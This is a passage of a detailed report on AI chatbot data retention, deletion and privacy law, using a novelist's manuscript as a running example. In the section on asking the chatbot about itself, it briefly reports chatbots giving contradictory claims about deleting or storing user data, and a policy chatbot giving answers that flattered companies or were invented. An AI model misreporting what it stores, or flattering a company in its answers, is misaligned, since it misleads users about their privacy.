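| Host B | The chapter and the other ending | 27 April |
| Model maker | Nothing | Never had a copy |

The chapter is exposed until the last company deletes it. For each company *i*, let *s* be the day its retention period starts and *r* the length of the period:

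last day of exposure = max(*s*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ)

The last copy of the chapter expires on 27 April, more than six weeks after she deleted it. Without the switch to Host B, it would have expired on 9 April. Adding a host can delay the expiry but never bring it forward, and it always adds a company that could be breached or subpoenaed. If she had left the chapter in the app, the app's copy would have had no end date.

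Even occasional switching can have this effect. If one request in twenty goes to Host B and she makes 40 requests while revising the chapter, Host B has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of receiving it at least once. OpenRouter can fall back from one provider to another automatically. It offered models from more than 80 providers in August 2026, according to Contrary Research's *OpenRouter*, though most individual models will have far fewer hosts.

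Developers want the fallback because an app that depends on one host stops working when that host does. They can keep the fallback and still limit the number of companies involved by excluding hosts whose retention periods they dislike. The novelist cannot do this because the settings are in the developer's account.

Other developer choices could add entries to the table. If the developer turned on private logging, OpenRouter would also store the text. A web search plugin might send a passage to a search company. If a host's safety software wrongly flagged the courtroom evidence as dangerous, that host might keep the chapter much longer than usual.

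### Whom to ask for deletion

The novelist should send her deletion request to the writing app's company, which is normally the controller and is the only firm she has a contract with. If it has to erase her data, it generally also has to tell the companies it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company can delete her project, any files or conversations it stored with the model maker, and its own logs. It probably cannot remove a single chapter from a host's abuse-monitoring log, so she would have to wait for that entry to expire.

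Writing to the host directly is unlikely to help, because the host received the request from a router and may know nothing about her except what is in the text. It might need her to send the chapter again in order to find it. For the same reason, a stranger who broke into the host's logs would find no account name with the story, although chapter nine might identify the family anyway.

OpenRouter would also have trouble finding the data of someone who uses a developer's app, since its customer is the developer. OpenRouter states on its help site that it does not support deletion requests for activity logs and has no plans to, because it keeps them for operational and compliance reasons. Yet its privacy policy invites people to request deletion of their data by email. These statements are consistent if activity logs contain only metadata and the policy concerns account details and stored content.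 However, the help page does not define activity logs, so a developer who had turned on private logging could not be sure that the saved text could be deleted. OpenRouter's refusal also does not override a legal right to erasure, where someone has one.

If the novelist used RouterChat, she would have her own OpenRouter account and could choose the hosts and privacy settings herself. She would also have to find the right setting for free models, notice the Safety Retention default and write to OpenRouter if something went wrong.

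### When the API protects more than the chatbot

Another company's app might leave fewer lasting copies of the novelist's work than the model maker's own chatbot if it keeps her history on her own device and sends requests to a paid API. With the default settings on a personal account, OpenAI trains on her ChatGPT conversations and keeps them until she deletes them. When she sends the chapter through the API, OpenAI does not train on it and normally deletes its log within 30 days without her having to ask. The difference is larger with Claude, where a chat can be kept for five years on a personal account with training on.

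The API's privacy advantage depends on the developer's choices and on whether the app's company is trustworthy. It is also smaller for careful users. Someone who turns off training in ChatGPT and deletes each chat the same day has roughly the same 30-day exposure as on the API, without involving another company. The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI also covered most API traffic.

Google's paid API can keep the novelist's text longer than the Gemini app does. The API keeps it for 55 days, while the app keeps chats for 18 months by default. But if she turns Keep activity off in the app, Google normally keeps her chats for only 72 hours.

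## Why users expect more privacy than they get

The novelist needs to know that ChatGPT and a writing app keep her text under different rules before she can compare them. Studies suggest that many people do not know the rules of even the chatbot they use every week. This research is still limited, and *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that most of it consists of small interview studies and surveys confined to one country.

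### What users know and what they type

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly, drawn from a sample of 3,270 people close to the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Of these users, 53.8% did not know that companies could use their chats to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that companies did not. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out.

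Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, got higher figures from 211 British people who used chatbots at least monthly. In their survey, 75.8% had heard of companies training on chats, 28.9% knew about the opt-out, and only 39.8% had heard that a company's staff might read chats. Part of the gap between the surveys probably comes from the questions, because Malki's team explained training and described an example before asking whether people had heard of it. They suspect that many participants had only a vague idea of data "improving" an app. Both surveys recruited through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, so the wider public may know less.

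Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) state in the abstract of *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* that 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of privacy risks. That figure deserves little weight because the sample was only 41 people, mostly students and staff at a university, and they never derive the figure in the results section. The same percentage of participants took at most one protective step when using chatbots, but that measures behaviour rather than understanding.

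In the same study, participants answered scripted questions about a pet, a graduation or a morning routine, some in a chatbot window and some on an online form. Answers given to the chatbot were longer, averaging 396 characters compared with 254 on the form, and contained more unrequested details.

People also reveal a lot in real chats. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,000 English conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Trust No Bot*. Software found names, organisations, web addresses or other identifying details in over 70% of them, and almost 15% mentioned other sensitive subjects, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

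Those shares may not hold for ordinary ChatGPT use. The conversations came from WildChat, a dataset whose makers offered free access without an account to people who agreed to share their chats. Some users may have chosen it to keep embarrassing requests away from OpenAI. In the sample that was not limited to one chat per user, story writing was the most common task, and much of it was erotic or based on existing TV shows and books. The software also counted the names of fictional characters, because it could not tell whether the brother in a chapter like the novelist's was real.

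### Expecting deletion to be immediate

Malki's team showed people a mock-up of a chatbot with a "Delete all chats" option and asked when they thought each result would follow.

| Expected result of deleting all chats | Immediately | Within days | Within weeks, months or years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I lose access to the chats | 90.0% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| The company permanently deletes the chats | 76.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
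| The model loses what it learned from them | 31.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 47.4% |

The second row is the best evidence that people take "gone from my list" to mean "deleted". Very few expected a delay as long as the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic allow for deletion. For most chats, being wrong by a month does little harm. Being wrong about copies kept for years is more serious, but the survey did not ask about those. The third row shows that over 40% expected their data to be gone from the model itself within days, which no large chatbot company promises.

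*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) covers 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. All were unsure how companies handle data. Their suggestions for deleting a chat included closing the browser and asking the chatbot to delete it. One said she would type "Delete" but doubted it would work.

Surfshark's *Data retention and AI chatbots* (2025) describes Octavius, a customer service worker who could no longer afford his therapist and used ChatGPT instead. He thought that deleting his chat history had erased everything, but when he asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it still had his details. Saved memories would explain this, since they can remain after the chats they came from are deleted.

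### Confusing training with storage

A user who turns off training might assume that the company no longer stores their chats. Neither British survey covered this, so they don't show how common the mistake is. Malki's team did ask what turning off training does. Of their respondents, 54% correctly said that it stops future training and leaves past training in place, 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned from them, and 10% thought it would do nothing.

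Apps may encourage the confusion by using one setting for both chat history and training. The switch in Malki's mock-up was called "Chat history and training", a combination based on real apps, and Google's Keep activity setting still controls both.

One student in another study relied too heavily on the training opt-out. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students a copy of ChatGPT's interface and everyday tasks, such as summarising emails and searching a lease, using material that contained personal details. After opting out of training and turning off memory, this student stopped removing names from prompts, saying of the company's promise not to train, "I trust them for that". But the opt-out does not prevent abuse-monitoring logs, breaches or subpoenas.

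*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that people were much less willing to use a chatbot with a training opt-out than one with a delete button. The most common reason was confusion about how training works. Mentioning an opt-out may also alert people to training they had not thought about, which gives companies little commercial reason to make the setting prominent.

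### Asking the chatbot about itself

When a user asks a chatbot what it stores, the model generates its answer by predicting likely words, as it does with all its text. It cannot look up what is on the servers unless the company has connected it to the relevant records.

In 2025, Surfshark, which sells privacy software, tested how ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity respond when a user asks them to forget personal information. Its staff ran six scripted chats on each, revealing details such as a name, job and salary, and finished by asking, "Can you forget everything you know about me?" The same chatbot sometimes replied in one chat that it could delete the data and in another that it had never stored any. Meta AI was the most consistent, pointing to its privacy page in five of the six chats.

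The chatbots also had information that was not in the scripts. ChatGPT once used the researcher's real name, taken from the account, instead of the invented one. Gemini gave the researchers' real location in one chat and Meta AI did so in three. Surfshark attributes this to the researchers' IP addresses. It sells a tool for hiding IP addresses, so it benefits when people worry about them. But its main finding requires little interpretation, because two contradictory answers from one chatbot cannot both be right.

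Giving a model the right document helps only partly. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) tested a chatbot that answered questions about companies' privacy policies. Its errors included 13 incomplete answers, 12 that were too flattering to the company and five that were invented. When asked where TikTok sends data, it said the data went mainly within TikTok and to "trusted" recipients. Today's models should do better, and one that searches the web can quote a current help page. A user could learn the company's rule from that page, but not whether the company had deleted a particular chat.

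A model playing a character is even less reliable on this point, as the Character.AI "therapist" that promised confidentiality showed.

### Feeling that a chat is confidential

People who use chatbots for emotional support often tell them things they would not tell another person, according to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026). These users said they did so because the chat feels private and the chatbot does not judge them. The paper calls this sense of privacy illusory, because courts can demand the chats and the American law that protects medical records does not cover them.

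"Illusory" is a little too strong a word for the privacy users get, because someone who discusses a problem with a chatbot to hide it from friends and family will usually succeed, and that may be the kind of privacy they care about most. But users are mistaken if they expect the protection a therapist would give, with a professional duty of confidentiality and legal limits on who can see the notes.

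*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) studied 21 people who discussed their mental health with general chatbots and found that ten disguised or held back some details. One asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a fictional character. That might mislead a reviewer who saw the chat without her name, but the company would still store it under her account.

Some users do have doubts about their privacy. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), about half the participants wanted to know who could access their conversations, and a few wanted companies to delete chats automatically.

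### Mistakes about apps and APIs

Users can misunderstand their privacy in more ways when another company's app sits between them and the model, and researchers have hardly studied this. The closest study is *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), which compared Gemini connected to Google's own services with ChatGPT connected to the travel company Expedia. Participants worried less about ChatGPT with Expedia, even though it involved two companies. They saw ChatGPT as a simple go-between, while their ideas about Gemini were more varied. This finding may not apply to writing apps, where users interact with the other company's app and don't see the model maker.

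Three mistakes seem likely from the companies' documents, but no study shows how many people make them.

The first mistake is to apply the model maker's consumer policy to an app that only uses its API. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that model makers decide how far their own policies apply in such cases. If the novelist relied on ChatGPT's policy for her writing app, she would worry needlessly that OpenAI trains on her chapter by default. She might also believe that OpenAI's deletion promise covered the app's copy, which could harm her.

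OpenAI and Google both log paid API prompts by default, so another mistake is to assume that API access means no logs. Their promise not to train on the data makes this an easy mistake. Developers are more likely than ordinary users to make it, and they may repeat it in their apps' privacy statements.

There is slightly more evidence that people expect payment to buy privacy. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), an analysis of problems that users reported with chatbots, quotes a complaint about Gemini: "They train on your data whether you pay or not." One complaint is weak evidence of how many others expect the same. The expectation is reasonable, because paying does give users more privacy on Google's API and in Midjourney's more expensive plans. On chatbots, the type of account matters more than the price, since OpenAI's paid personal plans have the same training default as its free plan.

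### Whether users know and accept the trade

The simplest explanation is that people do not know what happens to their chats. If so, telling them should change what they do, and Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' study of ten students offers some support. The researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none opened the privacy settings. In the second, when students tried to send personal details, a panel offered to disguise the details and showed the settings for training and memory. Eight students noticed the settings, and five used at least one.

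The panel did not persuade everyone. One student said she would opt out, but left training on after reading a description of the setting modelled on ChatGPT's. The study involved ten students working with invented data, so it cannot show how people treat their own secrets over months of use.

The other explanation is that people know enough about how their data is used and accept it in exchange for useful tools. In Malki's survey, 61 people knew about the opt-out and at most 15 had used it. Participants were also less worried about training than about any other practice, with 73.9% slightly concerned or not concerned at all. The 19 users interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) constantly weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience. A manager told Surfshark that she was "very aware" of what she shared but that it didn't matter, because the tools helped her thrive at work.

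Researchers call the gap between people's worries and their behaviour the "privacy paradox". Tran, Lu and colleagues found a "stark disconnect" of this kind among 300 American ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Although 82% of them considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, many had discussed their health, finances or legal problems with ChatGPT.

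Scholars disagree about whether this is a paradox. Some argue that people weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks, in a "privacy calculus", and decide the benefits are greater. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in a 2020 article that there is no paradox, because a choice about one risk in one situation does not show how much a person values privacy in general. Ive's team found that even participants with privacy expertise often spoke freely to the test chatbot, and linked this to the paradox. But the team had promised to anonymise the answers and keep them from outside companies, so speaking freely was sensible.

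A third view is that people have given up on protecting their privacy. Malki's team warn against mistaking resignation for indifference, and several of their participants thought nothing they did would make a difference. In the mental health study, the 11 people who took no precautions gave reasons that included futility, trust and altruism. Cost also often outweighed their privacy worries, and a person who cannot afford a therapist has not freely accepted a company's retention period.

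Tran's respondents also refused to trade personal data for better services, even for premium features worth $200, which makes it hard to believe that they had already made such a trade happily. But the offer was hypothetical, and they might have answered a real one differently.

Many people have heard that platforms train on user data and few mind, so acceptance probably explains a good deal about how they respond to training. It explains much less about human review or how long copies are kept, because people cannot accept terms they have never heard of. Knowing about these practices may not be enough for people to protect their privacy, either. *Engagement-Optimized Care* found that people who knew more about data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful, and that what they could do depended on the tools companies gave them.

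Resignation can also keep people from using privacy tools that work. One of Malki's participants said that even avoiding chatbots didn't protect people because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". Someone who believes that has little reason to look for the delete button, although it removes most chats within a month.

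## How to check whether a company deleted your data

A test can reveal a copy that should have been deleted, but it can't prove that every copy is gone, because users see only what the company's servers send back. The full procedure takes months, so it is worth doing only for a text that matters, such as the novelist's chapter nine.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
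| 1. Export the account's data | Which chats the company links to the account | Data outside the export, such as safety logs |
| 2. Delete the chat, files, memories and shared links | That they have left the account | What remains on other systems |
| 3. Wait until the company's stated period ends | Nothing yet, but any copy found afterwards breaks the promise | Whether anyone deleted anything |
| 4. Open old links and look through memory | A copy that the app can still reach | Copies that the app does not use |
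| 5. Export again | A chat still linked to the account | The same gaps as the first export |
| 6. Send an access request | Copies in logs and at other companies | Copies the company overlooks or cannot link to the user |
| 7. Send an erasure request | Whether the company refuses, and why | Whether staff did what the reply says |
| 8. Complain to a regulator | What investigators find inside the company | Often nothing for a long time |

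Before deleting a chat, a user could add an invented phrase to it, such as a made-up name for a cat, and use that phrase nowhere else. If the phrase later appears in a data export or in the assistant's reply to a new chat, it almost certainly came from the deleted chat. The chatbot's own answer about whether it still has the data is not evidence either way.

She should keep the account open until she has finished checking. Without it she cannot test old links, and the company may be unable to confirm that she wrote the chat she is asking about. A browser sometimes shows a saved copy of a page, so she should open the links on a device that has never loaded them.

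A second export that no longer shows your data does not prove that the company deleted it, because exports can be incomplete. Canadian regulators who investigated ChatGPT found that OpenAI's exports did not always include everything the company held about a user, and that the files were hard to read, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Users could request more, but OpenAI did not make that option easy to find. OpenAI agreed to make the exports clearer by early November 2026, six months after the findings, according to the office's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*.

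Suppose she deletes the chat on 1 March. OpenAI's 30 days end on 31 March, so she repeats the tests on 1 April and sends an access request. Under British and EU law, the company has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex, so its reply is due by 1 May or, at the latest, 1 July. If she then sends an erasure request, the same time limits apply, and she would finish between 1 June and 1 October. Someone who cares more about removing the text than learning what the company held should send the erasure request straight away.

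A complaint needs only the date of the deletion, the company's stated period, the copy she found and the company's replies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the EU's main regulator for many large technology companies, has had a surge of complaints written with AI. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reported that it asks for something "short and to the point". The novelist lives in Edinburgh, so she would complain to the UK's regulator.

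### The rights behind the requests

An access request relies on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which the UK kept in nearly the same form after leaving the EU. The company must confirm whether it holds data about the person and provide a copy. It must also explain why it uses the data, who has received them and how long it will keep them. In the EU, a 2023 Court of Justice ruling normally entitles people to the recipients' names, although a privacy policy may list only categories of recipients. British courts can take that ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

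The novelist's request should name the data that an export is likely to leave out, including abuse-monitoring logs, safety scores, chats that reviewers have read, and copies used for training. The company can give her only the data it can link to her. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it provides access to training data only if it can verify that the material relates directly and uniquely to the person asking. Someone with a common name may learn only whether that name appears in the datasets. The regulators accepted that these datasets are hard to search but still found OpenAI's efforts inadequate.

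Erasure comes under Article 17, which is narrower than "delete everything about me". A person needs one of six grounds, according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a review by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
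- The person successfully objects to the use, or objects to direct marketing.
- The company used the data unlawfully.
- The law requires the company to erase them.
- The company collected them from a child, with consent, for an online service.

Even then, the company can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or certain archiving, research or statistical purposes. The exception for legal claims lets a company that is being sued keep chats its users want deleted. A company is more likely to keep an abuse-monitoring log by arguing that it still needs the log for security, in which case the first ground does not apply. The novelist would have a stronger case against a training copy, because she can object to training that rests on legitimate interests.

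A company that refuses has to give its reasons and mention the right to complain. The EDPB found that some organisations did neither.

Californians have similar rights under the California Consumer Privacy Act. They can ask for the data a company has collected about them and have it delete what it collected from them. The company has 45 days to answer and can take another 45. It can keep data for internal uses that a customer would reasonably expect, an exception that a chatbot company could try to interpret broadly. California's rules are clearer than Europe's about backups. A company can wait to delete backed-up data until it restores the backup or next uses it commercially. People can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general but normally cannot sue over an ignored deletion request.

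About twenty US states have general privacy laws with comparable rights to access and delete data. In other states, most people depend on what companies offer and on the FTC, which can hold companies to their promises. Brazil's law includes rights to access and deletion. Under Canada's federal law, people have a right to access, and companies are expected to dispose of data they no longer need. Australia's law includes a right to access, but its 2024 revision did not add a general right to erasure. The apps' export and delete buttons are generally available wherever the user lives.

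### The Google AI Studio tests

Google AI Studio is a website where people can try Gemini models. It saves their chats as files in Google Drive, so deleting a chat involves both AI Studio and Drive.

In the 2025 forum thread *Deleted chats remain accessible via direct URL in Google AI Studio*, a user reported that they could still open a deleted chat through a saved link more than two weeks later and ask new questions in it. Another user got the same result but found that a relative's account could not open the link, so the deleted chat was still private to its owner. A person whom *Google intentionally uses a "Delete" function that does not delete anything* (2026) identifies as a Google employee replied that they had replicated the problem and would report it to the team. Some links to deleted chats later led to a "Not found" page, though other users wrote that theirs still worked.

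*Deleted chats in Google AI Studio remain fully accessible and functional* reports a deleted chat that kept working for 32 days, probably because the file was in Google Drive's trash. AI Studio's delete button moved files there, where they stayed for 30 days unless the user emptied the trash, and AI Studio could evidently still open them. The poster had not emptied the trash and wrote that doing so removes a prompt permanently.

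A forum user from Hungary disputed that in June 2026. *Google AI Studio's "Delete" button is misleading* describes how the user deleted a chat, emptied the Drive trash and recovered the file with Google's official recovery tool. The chat reappeared, and the model continued it with the full context. *Google AI Studio Backend Retention* gives instructions for repeating the test and suggests waiting five to ten minutes before recovering the file. In *Proven data retention after deletion in Google AI Studio*, the tester describes a Drive activity log that records the file as permanently deleted on 8 June, restored and used, then deleted again on 11 June.

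The tester concluded that Google keeps every chat on separate servers and that deletion only hides it. That follows only if the Drive file points to the chat without containing it. *Technical Evidence Demonstrating That Google AI Studio’s “Delete” Function Does Not Delete* says in one passage that the file "contains no data", but in a later one that it includes the text of the chat.

Other users' experience supports the later passage. In *Chat save format*, a user describes downloading the file from Drive, converting it to text and pasting it into a new chat to continue the conversation. The Chrome Web Store's *Google AI Studio* file reader turns the same files into readable transcripts. If the file holds the whole conversation, AI Studio can read a restored file and send the text to the model with the next question, so it would not need a second copy.

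The tester's best counter-argument, in *NOYB Has Contacted Me*, is that AI Studio opens a file recovered with Google's tool but does not recognise one that a user has downloaded and uploaded again. The tester concludes that the recovered file reconnects to a conversation on Google's servers. But a reply in *Saved prompt history extension?*, which the tester attributes to Google staff, says that Drive marks the original file with special metadata that a fresh upload lacks. Recovery restores the original file with its metadata, so a hidden copy is not needed to explain this difference either.

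The tester's theory has some basis, since *Caught by the Anchor* points to Google's Interactions API, which stores conversations by default. But the recovery test gives the same result whether AI Studio reads the chat from the Drive file or from a server. A better test would change the text inside the file but keep its metadata. If AI Studio then showed the changed text, it would be reading the file.

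The time between deletion and recovery also matters. Another user in the same thread could not reproduce the result on several family accounts, and explained that Drive keeps deleted files recoverable for 25 days. The dated recovery came within three days of the deletion. A chat recovered after the 25 days had passed would be much stronger evidence against Google.

The tests show that AI Studio's delete button left chats usable for weeks, and that Google could still recover a file after a user had emptied the trash. Those are shortcomings for anyone who took "delete" literally. According to the tester, Google has since changed the message to say that the prompt moves to the trash and will be permanently deleted after 30 days. The tester also reports that Google did not answer two registered letters that arrived in May 2026. If they contained a valid GDPR request, missing the one-month deadline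 would be a breach regardless of what the tests prove.

The tests could not detect the copies that Google says it keeps, such as the abuse-monitoring logs its developer service holds for 55 days. Anyone who wants to delete an AI Studio chat should still empty the Drive trash and check a month later that the old link no longer opens.

### Companies that broke deletion promises

The best-documented U.S. cases of companies failing to delete data come from the FTC, which can demand a company's internal records. Neither of the main precedents concerns a chatbot.

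Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and told users that it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. In January 2021, the FTC alleged that until at least October 2019 the company had not deleted any of them. The settlement imposed no fine but required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos, the facial data it had derived from them, and the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

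In May 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. According to the complaint, Amazon deleted recordings when parents asked but failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. Amazon said it kept recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them and improve Alexa's speech recognition. It agreed to pay $25 million but denied that it had broken the law.

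Alexa transcripts could remain after a user deleted the recordings, just as a chatbot's memories can remain after a user deletes the chat. Checking old links and requesting a second export might not have revealed the transcripts, because they were still in the company's databases. The Everalbum order is a more useful precedent for training because it required the company to delete models as well as data.

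Both cases were based on what the companies had told people or, for children's data, on a specific federal law. It is harder to accuse a company of breaking its promises if it made none about backups or de-identified copies.

### European action on chatbots

European regulators can enforce the GDPR whatever a company promises, but they have issued few final decisions about chatbots. In the best-known one, announced in December 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for informing users poorly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first generative AI fine under the GDPR. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to report a March 2023 breach that had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. None of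 these findings concerned deletion.

On 18 March 2026, Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the decision by Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, to fine OpenAI €15 million. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office takes the lead on its cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company in February 2024, nine months before the Garante finished its case. The court held that a case must move to the new lead authority if no final decision exists yet, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

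The Court of Rome never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's summary, argues that the authority's procedural defeat is in practice a defeat on the merits. That is true for the fine, which OpenAI no longer has to pay, but the Irish regulator could still take up the allegations.

By March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same analysis says regulators won changes without lasting fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and introduced a training opt-out. Ireland's regulator also persuaded Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, and went to court before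 X agreed to stop using such posts to train Grok.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission still prefers this approach. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, and had now committed not to. Its September report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has chapters on transparency, the right to object and data minimisation, but no separate chapter on erasure.

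Regulators have looked at erasure more generally. For the EDPB's review, 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations during 2025. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Their findings match several of the problems with chatbots:

- Some organisations treated closing an account as erasure while keeping the person's data in internal systems.
- Many left backups out of erasure requests without giving a reason.
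- Some replaced deletion with anonymisation but only masked part of the data, which does not meet the GDPR's standard.

The review covered few companies like OpenAI. More than half of the answers came from public bodies, and most organisations reported no erasure requests in the previous two years. Still, if hospitals and retailers have difficulty deleting data from backups, a company with billions of chats probably does too.

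A complaint can lead to an order to erase data, but rarely to a large fine. The review's examples include a €6,000 fine in the Netherlands for ignoring removal requests and a €70,000 fine, reduced on appeal, for a Finnish parking company. Ireland settles most such complaints amicably. Contested cases can take far longer. PPC Land cites a May 2018 complaint about Meta that was still in dispute in January 2025.

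Canada's regulators found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data and had not given people adequate ways to access, correct and delete their information. OpenAI has since adopted formal retention schedules. It also promised to confirm by early November 2026 that it had put strong protections on retired datasets, and to review regularly whether it still needs them.

### Backups, logs and audits

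A backup is a copy of a whole system at one moment, and the company keeps it offline or locked so that an attacker cannot alter it. Removing one person's chat could damage the rest, so the EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable. The EDPB expects organisations to record erasure requests instead, and to apply them again if they restore the backup. The user cannot see this record or know whether staff would follow it.

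Users also can't search a company's logs in the app, and the company may file them under a request number instead of a name. The company answers an access request by searching its own systems, so the reply will omit any log its staff forgot to search. Hardly anyone gets to examine the storage itself outside an investigation or a lawsuit such as the *Times* case.

Independent audits fill part of this gap. The most common is SOC 2, an American accounting standard. An auditor checks a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The confidentiality and privacy criteria cover data disposal, so a report limited to security may include little about deletion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Companies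 can also be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

The company decides which products the audit covers. These reports are usually requested by business customers, so the audit may not cover a consumer app. Companies often share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement. The novelist's publisher could probably get the report and check whether it covers the product she uses and whether the auditor tested any deletions.

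Auditors also test only a sample of deletions. If a share *p* of deletions fails and the auditor tests *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 25 tests, an auditor has about a 93% chance of finding a fault that affects one deletion in ten, but only a 22% chance of finding one that affects one in a hundred. At a company that handles millions of deletions, the rarer fault would leave tens of thousands of chats undeleted.

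## Choosing a service that keeps fewer copies

Users can rarely prove that a company deleted a text, so it is safer to choose a service that never stores it in readable form. The table compares five options for someone like the novelist.

| Option | Copies it avoids | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | Training copies, memories and chat history | The user can't return to the chat later | The company keeps the text for days or weeks, and longer if software flags it |
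| Business account | Training copies | A subscription | Administrators can read the chats |
| API with zero data retention (ZDR) | The model maker's logs | The model maker's approval | The app keeps its own copy, and some features still store data |
| Chatbot on a sealed processor | Copies that the operator can read | A smaller choice of models | A hardware flaw, or software that sends the text elsewhere |
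| Model on the user's own device | All copies on company servers | A capable device and a weaker model | Copies remain on the device |

Temporary chats are free and suit a text that the user needs only once, but they are awkward for a long project. If the novelist revised chapter nine in a new temporary chat on each of ten evenings, she would have to paste it in ten times, and OpenAI or Anthropic could keep each copy for up to 30 days.

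Qualifying organisations with business accounts can choose how long OpenAI keeps their data and manage their own encryption keys, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. But if the novelist used her publisher's account, the publisher would make those choices.

### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the model maker processes the prompt to produce a reply but does not routinely store either afterwards. OpenAI offers this to API customers. ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans have never had it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

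ZDR has several exceptions, which OpenAI lists for developers:

| Data | What OpenAI does under ZDR |
|---|---|
| Prompts and replies in the abuse-monitoring log | Leaves them out |
| Replies that the API would otherwise save for 30 days | Does not save them, even if the developer asks |
| Cached calculations | Keeps them encrypted for up to 24 hours |
| Spoken replies | Keeps them for an hour |
| Replies produced in background mode | Keeps them for about ten minutes |
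| Conversations, files and vector stores | Keeps them until the developer deletes them |
| Images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material | Keeps them for manual review |

ZDR removes the customer's text from the log, but OpenAI does not promise to remove the labels that its classifiers attach.

OpenAI has to approve each ZDR customer, and the customer must accept extra conditions and take responsibility for its users' behavior. Approved customers can instead choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which also keeps text out of the log but allows features that store data.

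The novelist would almost certainly not get zero data retention (ZDR) as an individual, but the company behind her writing app might. That company's agreement would cover only the model maker's copy, so the app could still hold her manuscript for years. Anthropic's ZDR has similar gaps to OpenAI's, since it does not cover batches, uploaded files or the sessions of agents that Anthropic runs for customers.

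She could ask the app's company which model makers it uses, whether it has a zero data retention agreement with each of them, and which features store data. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) suggests that buyers also ask about metadata, safety signals and who holds the encryption keys.

### The 2026 dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days on every platform. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their chats. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models but had to accept retention to use the new ones. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that they could turn on retention for one part of their account and leave ZDR on elsewhere.

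The change was larger for customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, because Amazon normally does not pass their prompts to model makers. AWS's *Data retention* states that customers had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amazon then shared their prompts and replies with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. If a customer had chosen zero retention, Amazon blocked the request.

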